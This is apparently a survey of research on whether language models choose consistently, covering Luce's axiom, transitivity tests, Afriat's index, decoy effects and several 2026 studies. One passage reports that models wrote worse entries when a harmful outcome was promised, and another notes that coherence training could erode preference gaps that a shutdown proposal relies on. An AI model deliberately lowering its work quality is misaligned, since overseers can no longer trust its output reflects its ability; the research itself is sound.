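In elimination by aspects, a model Tversky proposed in 1972, the agent picks a feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked. It drops every option that lacks the feature and repeats until one option is left. Suppose the menu contains A, B and a copy of B, and the agent picks a feature of A with probability 0.6 and a feature that B shares with its copy with probability 0.4. In the second case, B and its copy both remain, and the agent picks one of them with equal probability.

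This second answer is more sensible. If A is a train and B a bus, adding a second bus in a different colour gives nobody a reason to stop taking the train. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's axiom in 1960. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) gives a version with three buses. The agent chooses any one bus over the train with probability 0.6, but when the train and all three buses are available, it chooses each bus with probability 0.2 and the train with probability 0.4. These choices violate Luce's axiom, but that is not a fault in the agent.

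Recording only the most frequent answer from each menu can also mislead testers. In the bus example, the agent most often picks the bus when there is one and the train when there are three buses, so a tester who recorded only those answers would see a violation of α. Many testers set a language model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero, so that it always gives its most probable answer. At that setting, an agent with these probabilities would actually violate α, even though its original random pattern was sensible.

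Whether two options count as copies depends on the agent. Gul and colleagues call two options duplicates if swapping one for the other never changes the probabilities of choosing the other options. Someone who cares about colour may treat a red bus and a yellow bus as different, even if they are mechanically alike. Before running a clone test on options that aren't exact copies, a tester should therefore check that the agent responds the same way to each when the other is absent.

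In *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026) ran clone tests on small AI models that choose from a list in a single step. Such a model scores each option and converts the scores to probabilities with softmax, a formula that makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the option's score. If adding an option doesn't change the other scores, softmax automatically satisfies Luce's axiom, and copies of a wrong answer draw probability away from the right one.

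In one test, a model classified a bank customer's question about the interest rate on a credit card. It gave the correct category a probability of 0.91 and a category for finding cash machines 0.03. After the researchers added five paraphrases of the cash-machine category, the correct one fell to 0.17. If each paraphrase had scored the same as the original, Luce's axiom would have predicted a fall to about 0.79. This model reads all the options together, so the paraphrases also changed its scores. The original cash-machine category rose to 0.58, which violates regularity as well as Luce's axiom. The red bus/blue bus argument about duplicate options cannot justify this increase.

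Under Ahmmed and Tuhin's definition of clone invariance, when copies of an option are added, the other options keep their probabilities and the copies share what the original had. Elimination by aspects gives the same result. For a model that scores options separately, Ahmmed and Tuhin obtain it by dividing each option's weight by the number of near-copies on the list. In the example with A and B, the weights become 3, 1 and 1, which restores the probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The correction is unreliable when the copies have already distorted the scores.

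### Measuring noise

An agent with a transitive ranking will sometimes produce a cycle by accident. If it follows its ranking 90 per cent of the time on each of three pairs, it will produce a cycle in 9 per cent of single passes through the pairs. An indifferent agent that tosses a coin each time will produce one in a quarter of passes. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, criticize that study for classifying people with a home-made index of intransitivity, and they reclassify the same people using weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model. Both methods need estimates of how often the agent chooses each option in a pair, so the tester has to ask each question many times.

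An experimenter also has to decide whether she wants to show that the agent is intransitive or that it is transitive. The usual test assumes transitivity and looks for evidence against it, so a small experiment will often fail to reject transitivity. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead assumes that the agent is intransitive and tests whether the data can rule that out.

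If the earlier rates of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.55 come from 100 comparisons of each pair, the usual test finds no violation of transitivity. But 55 out of 100 is so close to an even split that the true rate could be below one half, which would make a cycle. Toyoda's statistic measures how badly the nearest intransitive pattern fits the data. Here it is about 1.0, and it must exceed 4.23 to exclude intransitivity at the 5 per cent level. At the same rates, the tester would need about 420 comparisons of each pair to reach that threshold, which does not rise with the number of options.

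A Bayesian comparison can give evidence for or against transitivity. Song and colleagues divide the probability of the observed answers under a transitive model by their probability under a model with no restrictions. They count a ratio above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity, a ratio below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

Comparisons across menus need large samples too. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in b's share from 50 to 60 per cent, at the 5 per cent significance level, a tester needs nearly 400 answers from each menu. Each answer should come from a fresh call, because within one conversation the agent may try to agree with its earlier answers, or it may follow a rule like Petersen's and refuse any option worse than one it gave up earlier.

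### Order, wording and the choice of menus

To separate the effect of an added option from the effect of order, the tester can offer {a, b} in both orders and {a, b, c} in all six, using each order equally often, so that a comes before b in half the prompts for each menu. The tester should then examine the results for each order separately before averaging them. Song and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders, with six ways of writing the odds and prizes and ten random seeds, and pooled the two orders. A model that always chose the first gamble would have pooled rates of 50 per cent for every pair. Those rates would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality even though the model had ignored the gambles.

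A model's answers may also vary with the wording of the question. The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends writing the formal problem first and then describing it in several ways. He counts a violation as real even if it appears only when answers to different descriptions are combined. That is reasonable if users will phrase their requests in different ways. But if the model has a different ranking for each wording, pooling the answers can create a cycle that is absent under every single wording, so the tester should report both the separate and the pooled results. Andrews also advises giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions, since it is unclear why a model's answers as a weather forecaster should agree with its answers in another role.

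A test needs enough menus to catch an agent that chooses badly. Suppose an agent picks once at random from every menu. With three options, its picks from the pairs will be transitive three times out of four. If we add the full menu, its picks will fit a ranking only one time in four. With four options and every menu of two or more, there are 20,736 possible patterns of picks and only 24 rankings, so the agent would pass less than once in 800 attempts.

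Which options are tested matters as much as how many. In a separate comparison with 36 students, Tversky found the circular pattern he was looking for in 13 with his original gambles, but in only six when he widened the gaps between the odds and in eight when he narrowed the gaps between the prizes. For his main experiment, he had screened 18 students and invited back the eight who looked most likely to be intransitive. He then collected new answers from them, mixing in other gambles so that they would not remember their earlier choices. A tester may search for difficult cases in this way, as long as she confirms them with fresh answers and does not present the failure rate among them as the agent's general failure rate.

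Whoever runs the test should write down beforehand what counts as the same option and which norms apply, so that nobody can excuse a violation afterwards by redescribing the options.

### Ruling out good reasons

Suppose an agent chooses a more often than b when only those two are available, but b more often than a when c is added, and the shift is too large to be noise. The tester still has to rule out the legitimate reasons for the menu to affect the choice.

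| Possible reason | How to exclude it |
|---|---|
| c is evidence about a or b | State the relevant facts about a and b, and mention c in both versions, changing only whether the agent can take it |
| A norm governs what one may take or leave | Use options that no such norm separates, and state every rule that the agent should follow |
| Turning c down would express something | Use a choice in which refusal has no audience, such as picking an insurance policy for a user |
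| c changes the regret from missing the best outcome, or offers a better choice when the odds are unclear | Make c worse than both a and b in every possible state |
| c duplicates a or b | Make c clearly worse than both, and not a near-copy of either |

Mentioning c in both versions, but making it unavailable in one, can directly test whether c affects the choice by conveying information. Luce and Raiffa's diner, for example, would order steak in both versions. The reason given for c's unavailability must not convey further information. "Sold out" might suggest that c is popular, whereas "not delivered to this address" suggests much less about its quality.

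The third camera in the earlier experiment does not meet the strictest standard, because it had a higher resolution than the better-rated camera. With 5 megapixels instead of 7, it would have been worse than both original cameras in resolution and rating. If adding this 5-megapixel camera shifts an agent towards one of the originals, and the tester has ruled out information and norms as explanations, it is very hard to see what good reason the agent could have for the shift.

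The strict test is less sensitive, however, because it misses some agents that break α on other menus. An agent that uses the Borda count, treating its criteria as voters, will not react to an option that comes last on every criterion, because that option adds the same number of points to both of the others. An agent that minimizes its largest regret will not react either. A tester should also use options that are worse than only one of the originals, as in the camera experiment. A shift there shows some menu dependence, but it is much weaker evidence of a mistake than a shift in the strict test.

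### Afriat's index for budget choices

When an agent divides a budget among goods, a tester can check whether its choices are inconsistent and measure by how much. Suppose a shopper has £12 each week. In the first week apples cost £1 and oranges £2, and she buys two apples and five oranges. In the second week the prices are reversed, and she buys five apples and two oranges. Each week she passed over the other week's basket, which would have cost only £9, so her two choices contradict each other.

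The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference rules out contradictions of this kind, including those that run through longer chains of choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of budget choices satisfies it exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function could have produced them all. (Concave means that an average of two baskets is worth at least the average of their utilities.)

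Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index, measures how far choices depart from the axiom. We count a rejected basket as worse than the chosen one only if it would have cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which no contradiction remains. For the shopper it is 9/12, or 0.75. One minus the index, here 0.25, is the share by which we would have to shrink her budgets to make her choices consistent.

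The index can equal 1 even when the axiom fails. This can happen when a rejected basket would have cost exactly as much as the chosen one, because the smallest reduction in the budget then removes that comparison. Andrews proves that this has probability zero if the tester draws prices independently from continuous distributions, the agent spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on the current prices and income. In the February 2026 draft of his paper, Andrews stated without these conditions that the penalty he builds from the index is zero exactly when the choices are rationalizable. He added the conditions in the August version.

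Even a perfect score on a budget test does not rule out the menu dependence in the camera experiment. Every budget contains many baskets that are worse than the chosen one in every respect, so the test never compares a menu with such options to one without them.

### From theorem to training penalty

Andrews proposes using theorems like Afriat's to evaluate and train AI systems. A developer would generate artificial choice problems, collect the model's answers, and calculate how far they are from answers a coherent agent could give. The developer could report that distance as a score or add it to the training loss. The calculation uses only the model's responses, so nobody has to label the right answers.

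He describes three penalties. For budget choices, the penalty is one minus Afriat's index. For probabilities, it is the largest sure profit per unit staked that someone could make by betting against the model. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5, a bettor who stakes half a unit against each gains 0.05 whatever the weather. This penalty is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent. For investments that pay different amounts in different states of the world, the penalty is zero exactly when one set of probabilities and one concave utility function for money could account for all the choices. The budget penalty is an exact test of consistency in this sense only under the conditions on prices and spending.

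These guarantees are stronger than those of a test that checks a few selected patterns. If the answers pass, no further analysis of them could show irrationality in the relevant sense, though answers to new questions could.

Andrews supports the proposal with proofs and other people's findings, and reports no experiments of his own. For example, Victor Aguiar and Nail Kashaev improved a forecasting model's predictions of consumer choices by fine-tuning it on artificial data that satisfied the generalized axiom. That suggests the axiom is useful for predicting people's choices, but it does not show that training with the penalty would make a language model's own choices more coherent, or that any improvement would carry over to new kinds of decision.

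Andrews also stresses that coherence does not restrict what a model pursues. Its probabilities and utilities could fit together and "both could be terrible". A shopping agent that spent every budget entirely on one useless product would have an efficiency index of 1. Training on the penalty alone might encourage such simple rules because they are easy to follow consistently. Andrews therefore intends the penalty only as an addition to other training signals.

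The choice of theorem also matters. Under the expected-utility penalty, aversion to unknown odds counts as an error, although Andrews notes that some people would want a system to have it. The budget penalty assumes a complete ranking. An agent with gaps in its preferences may choose differently on different occasions, which can register as a contradiction under the penalty. Training to reduce this penalty could then push the agent to fill the gaps, including those that Thornley's shutdown proposal depends on.

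## Do language models choose as if from one ranking?

In consistency tests of language models, some researchers have found that a single utility scale predicts a model's choices very well, while others have found that no single scale can account for them. These results conflict less than they seem to, because some tests measure only which option a model usually picks, while others also measure how often it picks that option or what price it puts on the difference between options.

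### Evidence for a single scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between possible states of the world. They wrote 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each prompt contained two of these, and the model had to answer only "A" or "B". Because 500 descriptions form 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to select the pairs likely to be most informative. They presented each selected pair in both orders and combined the answers into a choice rate.

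They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each option varies from one choice to the next around an average. If option x has average utility μₓ and standard deviation σₓ, the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The averages put all the options in one order, and the fit shows how well that order and its noise account for the choices.

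The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than one in a hundred randomly sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with one in four for an agent that chooses by coin toss. Larger models also chose more decisively, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign that preferences become more complete with scale. However, the prompt gave models no way to answer that they had no preference.

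Song and colleagues used harder choices between gambles taken from experiments on people, including gambles Tversky had designed to produce cycles. In one set, the prize falls from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents while the chance of winning rises from 7/24 to 11/24. They tested ten of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Five were base models, trained only to continue text, and five were chat or instruct versions, trained further to answer users.

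Song and colleagues had language models make 60,000 choices within five sets of five gambles. From these choices they calculated 600 Bayes factors, half to test weak stochastic transitivity and half to test a mixture of transitive rankings. Only 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation, ten against the mixture and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the prompt gave the odds as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize.

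Song and colleagues suggest that the extra training made the chat models' answers more variable. The base models may instead have had few preferences to be inconsistent about. The analysis pooled the two orders of each pair, so it could not detect a model that always took the first gamble. The base models' apparent consistency is therefore weak evidence that they rank gambles at all.

### How a good fit can hide cycles

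Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the utility measurements on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They used four kinds of outcome, with between 136 and 168 outcomes of each kind: saving followers of different religions, animals of different species, or people from different countries, and enacting political policies. For each model and kind of outcome, they set aside 5 per cent of the pairs and fitted a utility scale to choices from the rest. On average, the scales correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices in the pairs set aside, and the worst of the 28 scales predicted 88.9 per cent.

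Accuracy this high is compatible with systematic cycles. Suppose an agent chooses among 150 options in 50 groups of three. It ranks the groups consistently, but within every group it chooses a over b, b over c and c over a. A single ranking can match all its choices between groups and two of the three choices within each group. That ranking is wrong about only 50 of the 11,175 pairs, so it is 99.6 per cent accurate, even though every option belongs to a cycle. Randomly sampling triples would rarely find a cycle, because only 50 of the 551,300 possible triples are cycles. We therefore can't infer from high accuracy or a low rate of cycles how a model chooses among options that it values about equally.

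Many of the pairs in Zhou and Ackerman's study were probably easy choices. In three of the four domains, an outcome combined a type of beneficiary with a number saved, such as 60 giant pandas. The fitted utilities almost always rose with the number. A rule of always choosing the larger number would therefore predict many choices, whatever the model did when the numbers were similar.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how often a model makes each choice. If a scale predicts that a model will choose x over y 90 per cent of the time, and the model does so 55 per cent of the time, the prediction still counts as correct. Yet strong stochastic transitivity rules out a rate of 55 per cent when the model's other choices imply at least 90. Zhou and Ackerman set the temperature to zero when they measured preferences, so their data contain little information about these rates.

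### One noisy ranking or several?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied the rates directly. They gave seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, four tasks of 50 items each. In two tasks with correct answers, the models judged which of two American cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. In the other two, they judged which joke is funnier and which person a runaway car should sacrifice, with the car cases taken from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on moral dilemmas. The models compared all 1,225 pairs in each task repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings.

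To measure violations, they ranked the items by how often each one won. For every triple, they calculated how far the top item's win rate over the bottom item fell short of the level that strong transitivity requires, then averaged the shortfalls. They compared this average with those from 1,000 simulated datasets in which each win rate depended only on the gap between two items' overall records. The models' violations exceeded the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. The violations persisted when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately, so pooling different prompts cannot fully explain them.

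Every model violated the condition on every task, but this is not very informative because the size of the excess varied so much. The typical excess was 9 percentage points per triple for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine cases and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. An excess of 0.02 points is detectable in a large dataset but has no practical importance.

A single ordering could still explain these choices. Chawla and colleagues conclude that none can, but their test assumes that the noise is the same for every item. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows the noise to differ between items. Suppose x has an average utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, while y and z have averages of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. The model then predicts that the agent will choose x over y about 60 per cent of the time, y over z almost always, and x over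 z about 69 per cent of the time. These rates violate strong transitivity, even though the agent has one ranking and its utility for x just varies more.

Some of their examples are harder to explain this way. GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete more often than a male executive, and the executive more often than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. These majority choices form a cycle, which a single ranking could produce only through sampling error.

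The researchers' own explanation is that a language model switches between several rankings. They represent each ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, which scores every item and applies the softmax formula to each pair. On each comparison, the language model draws one of up to five such rankings. It then follows that ranking's scores or, with some probability, tosses a coin. To check for overfitting, the researchers hid all the comparisons of some pairs and predicted them from the others. In most combinations, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry scale, and it helped most on half-lives and the Moral Machine.

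On the Moral Machine cases, the fitted rankings sometimes look like moral outlooks. The human data split into three rankings. The largest, with a weight of 59 per cent, favours children and pregnant women, and another, with 26 per cent, favours doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, similar to the largest human one.

On factual questions, the extra rankings seem to reflect confusion. DeepSeek-R1 14B's dominant ranking put Denver 41st among the 50 cities, while two others, with a combined weight of 41 per cent, put it third. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. Triples that included Denver broke strong transitivity 13.8 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for the task as a whole.

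A mixture cannot explain everything that Chawla and colleagues found. In eight of the 28 combinations, the fitted model put almost all its weight on one ranking, even though their test had detected violations there. In one of these, OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the excess was nearly 8 points. A single Bradley–Terry ranking always satisfies strong transitivity, with or without the coin tosses, so those violations must have another source. For instance, the language model's choices might depend on different features in different pairs.

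At the other extreme, the method estimated almost five rankings, its maximum, for two combinations. In simulations, it recovered up to four rankings reliably but did worse with five. It also doesn't account for wording or order, so some of the rankings it finds may correspond to different prompts.

### Seven moral principles

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the mixture hypothesis more strictly. The model read one-sentence descriptions of two wrongs and had to choose the morally worse one. Each wrong violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. In one pair, a woman swerves her car to run over a squirrel, and a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team.

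The researchers used six blocks of seven wrongs, arranged by severity, which gave 126 pairs, and presented each pair in both orders. They tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all with reasoning turned off. They read the probabilities that each model assigned to "1" and "2" as its next token, rather than sampling many answers. This produced 60 sets of choice probabilities, one for each model, block and order.

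| Condition | Sets that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| One ranking predicts the likelier choice in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking predicts every choice with probability of at least 0.9 | 8 of 60 |
| Some mixture of rankings produces the probabilities | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 was the most consistent. It followed one ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, and did so with high probability in 6. DeepSeek followed one ranking in 9 sets but never with high probability throughout.

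A pass rate of 36 in 60 is far above chance, since only 0.24 per cent of the possible patterns of choice among seven options are transitive. But a preference for a position on the page can also produce a ranking. If the pairs followed one fixed sequence, a model that always chose the first situation would have transitive choices, and its ranking would reverse when the order was reversed. Something close to this happened with Grok in the fourth block, where physical care fell from first place to sixth and emotional care rose from sixth to first. Across all models and blocks, reversing the order, which is morally irrelevant, changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases.

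Although a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is also a mixture of rankings, the low score for mixtures need not contradict Chawla and colleagues, because the two studies applied different standards. Chawla and colleagues compared how well one ranking and several predict hidden choices, and a mixture can predict better without fitting exactly. Wasson and colleagues required an exact fit. Probabilities of 0.97 for a over b, 0.97 for b over c and 0.92 for a over c fail their test, because 0.97 + 0.97 − 0.92 is 1.02 and a mixture of rankings allows at most 1. Few people would call an agent with those probabilities inconsistent. GPT-5.2 must have had at least one set of this kind, as it passed the 0.9 test in six sets and the mixture test in only five.

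Averaging makes the mixture test easier to pass. If a model's choices form a cycle in one order and the reverse cycle in the other, the averages are all one half and pass both this test and the test for weak transitivity. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both tests and had nearly the same ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini's averages fitted a mixture, although none of its 12 separate sets did. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets.

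This may also explain why Song and colleagues, several of whom worked on both studies, found so much support for mixtures in the Llama models, whose answers they had pooled across orders. But averaging over the blocks is not always a mistake. The blocks use different wrongs to represent the same principle, so a model could reasonably rank fairness above sanctity in one block and below it in another.

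Seror (2024) reached a more favourable view of models' moral choices in an earlier study, *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, which gave about forty models a structured set of ethical scenarios. At least one model from every provider behaved as if it were nearly maximizing a utility function. This result is compatible with frequent failures on an exact test, because Seror's standard tolerates small departures and the finding concerns the best models from each provider.

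### Asking for amounts of money

The studies described so far infer a scale from choices, but shopping assistants and similar programs sometimes ask a language model for the numbers directly, such as how much a user would pay for a particular flight. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether these amounts agree with one another.

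Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay up to $300 for one hotel room and $250 for another. The rooms are priced at $220 and $200, so the user would gain $80 from the first and $50 from the second. The second room would have to be $30 cheaper to be equally attractive. In a fresh call, the researchers ask the model directly how much the second room's price would have to change to make the two equally attractive. If the model's answer is a $10 increase, that answer implies the user would choose the second room, while the earlier estimates imply the first.

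Six models answered each of 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels 15 times, on behalf of users whose tastes the prompt described. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The analysis let each item have any dollar value and assumed only that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price.

No model's answers fitted a single set of values. The researchers divided the questions into nine groups, by type of item and user, and five of the six models failed in all nine. Qwen failed in only four, but it had the largest average error on hotels, so its answers may have varied too much for 15 repetitions to reveal more failures. The best-fitting values still left an error of 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the typical price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels.

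Most of these failures concern how much better one offer is than another, and need not affect the ranking. Depending on the model, the direct answer differed reliably from the one implied by the separate valuations in 42 to 88 per cent of 48 comparisons. It clearly reversed the preferred offer in only 2 per cent (one comparison, for GPT-5.5) to 12.5 per cent (six, for Claude Opus 4.8).

Even the reversals are not violations of α, because the task changes along with the number of options. One question mentions a single item and calls for a maximum price, while the other mentions two offers and calls for an adjustment. A reversal might therefore be an effect of wording. The cause makes little difference if a program feeds both kinds of answer into one utility function, because the program's recommendation will depend on which question it used.

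Ford and colleagues also compared a direct answer with the sum of two smaller steps through an intermediate offer, using the same type of question throughout. The discrepancies were generally smaller, and no model had more than four clear reversals in 96 comparisons. This suggests that switching between types of question causes much of the inconsistency. The researchers did not ask people the same questions, so we cannot say whether the models are less consistent than people, whose stated prices are also known to depend on framing.

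### Why the results differ

All these studies are compatible with a rough ranking that predicts most of a model's choices between very different options, but they test for different degrees of consistency beyond that. *Utility Engineering* and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) check the direction of choices in triples, and a model can pass such a check even if its choice rates violate strong transitivity. Ford and colleagues' test is stricter still, since answers can put every pair of offers in the right order but still imply inconsistent amounts.

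Consistency also depends on the domain. It is easier to be consistent about whether to save 60 people or one than about which of two minor wrongs is worse. But models can be inconsistent even when a question has a correct answer, as the errors about city populations show. Violations on such questions are evidence of missing knowledge rather than conflicting values.

Reasoning before answering may help models choose more consistently. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but considerably better results when models used more reasoning tokens. Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off, and Song and colleagues allowed only a single token, so both may have underestimated what their models could do. But DeepSeek-R1 14B and OLMo 3 7B Think, which reason before they answer, still clearly broke strong transitivity in Chawla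 and colleagues' study.

Ford and colleagues tested some of the newest models in these studies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Consistency has tended to improve with scale and reasoning, so later models may well be more consistent when choosing between two options. It is less clear that they would give more consistent prices, because Claude Opus 4.8 had the most reversals of the six models in that study.

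### Do the preferences motivate anything?

A model might rank outcomes consistently and still not act to bring about the ones it ranks highest. Zhou and Ackerman measured utilities mainly to test whether models act on their rankings. They asked the same seven models to write essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. In the prompt, they described a competition and promised that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

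In each of 8,400 comparisons, a model wrote two entries for the same task. One prompt promised an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other promised one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcome. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges would notice.

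| Entry | Compared with | Share of decided comparisons won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome promised | Low-ranked outcome promised | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Model told it is "world-class" | Model told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome promised | No outcome promised | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

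Promising models an outcome they preferred did not reliably change the quality of their work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Asking for effort improved the work in 25 of them, so the models were able to do better and the judges could detect the improvement.

Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the promised outcomes were too similar in value to matter. Wider gaps in utility did not reliably produce wider gaps in quality. High-ranked outcomes also did not lead to better work than the ordinary prompt, although the appeal for effort, which promised funding for health care at a children's hospital, had easily produced better work than that prompt. Turning reasoning on for the essays did not change the result.

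They conclude that the preferences researchers elicit through forced choices do not work as incentives. Their evidence is good, but most of it compares a larger benefit with a smaller one. In three of the four domains, even the low-ranked outcomes involved saving a person or an animal. A writer who cared about both outcomes might do their best either way, but that would not explain why even promising to save 1,000 lives led to no better work than a prompt that promised nothing.

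When the promised outcome was harmful, however, it did affect the models' work. The models may have held back because they ranked those outcomes very low. They may equally have held back because their training encourages that reaction to harmful text, which was Zhou and Ackerman's basis for choosing the outcomes. Testing outcomes that a model ranks low but was never trained to avoid could separate these explanations.

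A preference might also affect behaviour in ways other than effort. Zhou and Ackerman discuss a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Advising someone where to donate involves choosing among outcomes, much like answering the questions researchers use to measure the preferences. A utility scale may therefore predict what a model recommends without predicting how hard it works.

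## Do language models change their choices when options are added?

Most tests offered a model only two options at a time, so they would have missed the agent in the first table, which chooses a over b until c is added. Two studies from 2026 compared how models treat the same two options with and without others on the list. In both, adding options changed how strongly models favoured one of the original two, even when they would almost never choose the added option.

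### A third portfolio worse than both

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return (2 to 18 per cent) and its standard deviation, a measure of risk (10 to 55 per cent). The model answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. For seven open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster read the probability of each letter from the model's internal scores. For most of the other five, they estimated it from repeated answers.

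To test menu invariance, they added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the others. There is no obvious good reason for this option to affect the choice between the first two, since the prompt already stated everything relevant about them and no norm of politeness applies. The researchers also varied the letter assigned to each portfolio and averaged the results, so that a preference for the letter A would cancel out.

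Their index compares the odds of choosing a over b before and after the third portfolio appears. If the odds change by a factor of k in either direction, where k is at least 1, the index is

2 / (1 + k).

It equals 1 if the odds stay the same, 0.67 if they double or halve, and 0.5 if they triple or fall to a third. The table shows each model's average, its score for transitivity, and an estimate of how decisively it chooses.

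| Model | Transitivity | Menu invariance | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.04 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.49 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.28 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.39 |
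| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.48 |

The transitivity score is the share of chains (a over b, b over c) that the model completed by preferring a to c. Four models never produced a cycle, yet their invariance scores ranged from 0.301 to 0.763. Buchanan and Foster scored four other conditions. Every model always favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk than the alternative, and its preferences changed smoothly as a portfolio gradually improved. Most models put nearly all their probability on the letters offered, but most also failed to treat two identical portfolios alike because they favoured one letter.

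### Strength of preference and order of preference

A model can have a low invariance score and still rarely reverse its choice. Suppose a model chooses a over b 99 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent of the time once c is present. Its odds fall from 99 to about 32, which gives a score of 0.49. Another model, which chooses a over b 55 per cent of the time and 45 per cent once c is present, has reversed its preference but scores 0.80. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' ranking of portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not, and that this instability affects choices only when a model is close to indifferent.

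The index also penalizes decisive models. The last column of the table comes from a utility function that the researchers fitted to each model's choices between pairs:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the model's aversion to risk. The column shows how much one extra unit of V adds to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Llama 3.1 8B has the best invariance score and is the least decisive of the twelve. Gemma 4 has the worst score and is the most decisive.

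Suppose, for simplicity, that the third portfolio changes a model's odds by the same factor on every menu. Gemma 4's score then implies a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B's a factor of about 1.2. Dividing the logarithm of each factor by the model's decisiveness gives the effect in units of utility, each worth one percentage point of expected return before the penalty for risk. The third portfolio affects Gemma's choices as much as a difference of 1.8 units between the other two would, and Llama's as much as a difference of 4.2. On this measure, the added option has a larger effect on Llama, which has the best score, than on Gemma, which has the worst.

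The researchers also suggest that sensitivity to position and sensitivity to the menu are related, but the results are mixed. Gemma 4 fits this explanation, since it almost always chose the same letter when the two portfolios were identical. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did the same, yet it has one of the higher invariance scores. Gemma 2 scored only 0.327, even though it split its choices between identical portfolios much more evenly.

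The study had no human participants, but the earlier camera experiment offers a rough comparison. The decoy in that experiment roughly doubled the odds of one camera against the other, which would give an index of about 0.65, within the models' range. However, that figure combines many people's choices, and the decoy was worse than only one of the original cameras.

### Training a model to ignore the third option

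Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to have a particular attitude to risk. They chose a target value of β and trained the model so that its log-odds between two portfolios would match the difference in V. They trained one version to be close to risk neutral, with a β of 0.0001, and another to be more risk-averse, with a β of 0.0045. On new menus, both versions behaved almost exactly as intended, with estimated values of 0.00009 and 0.0046.

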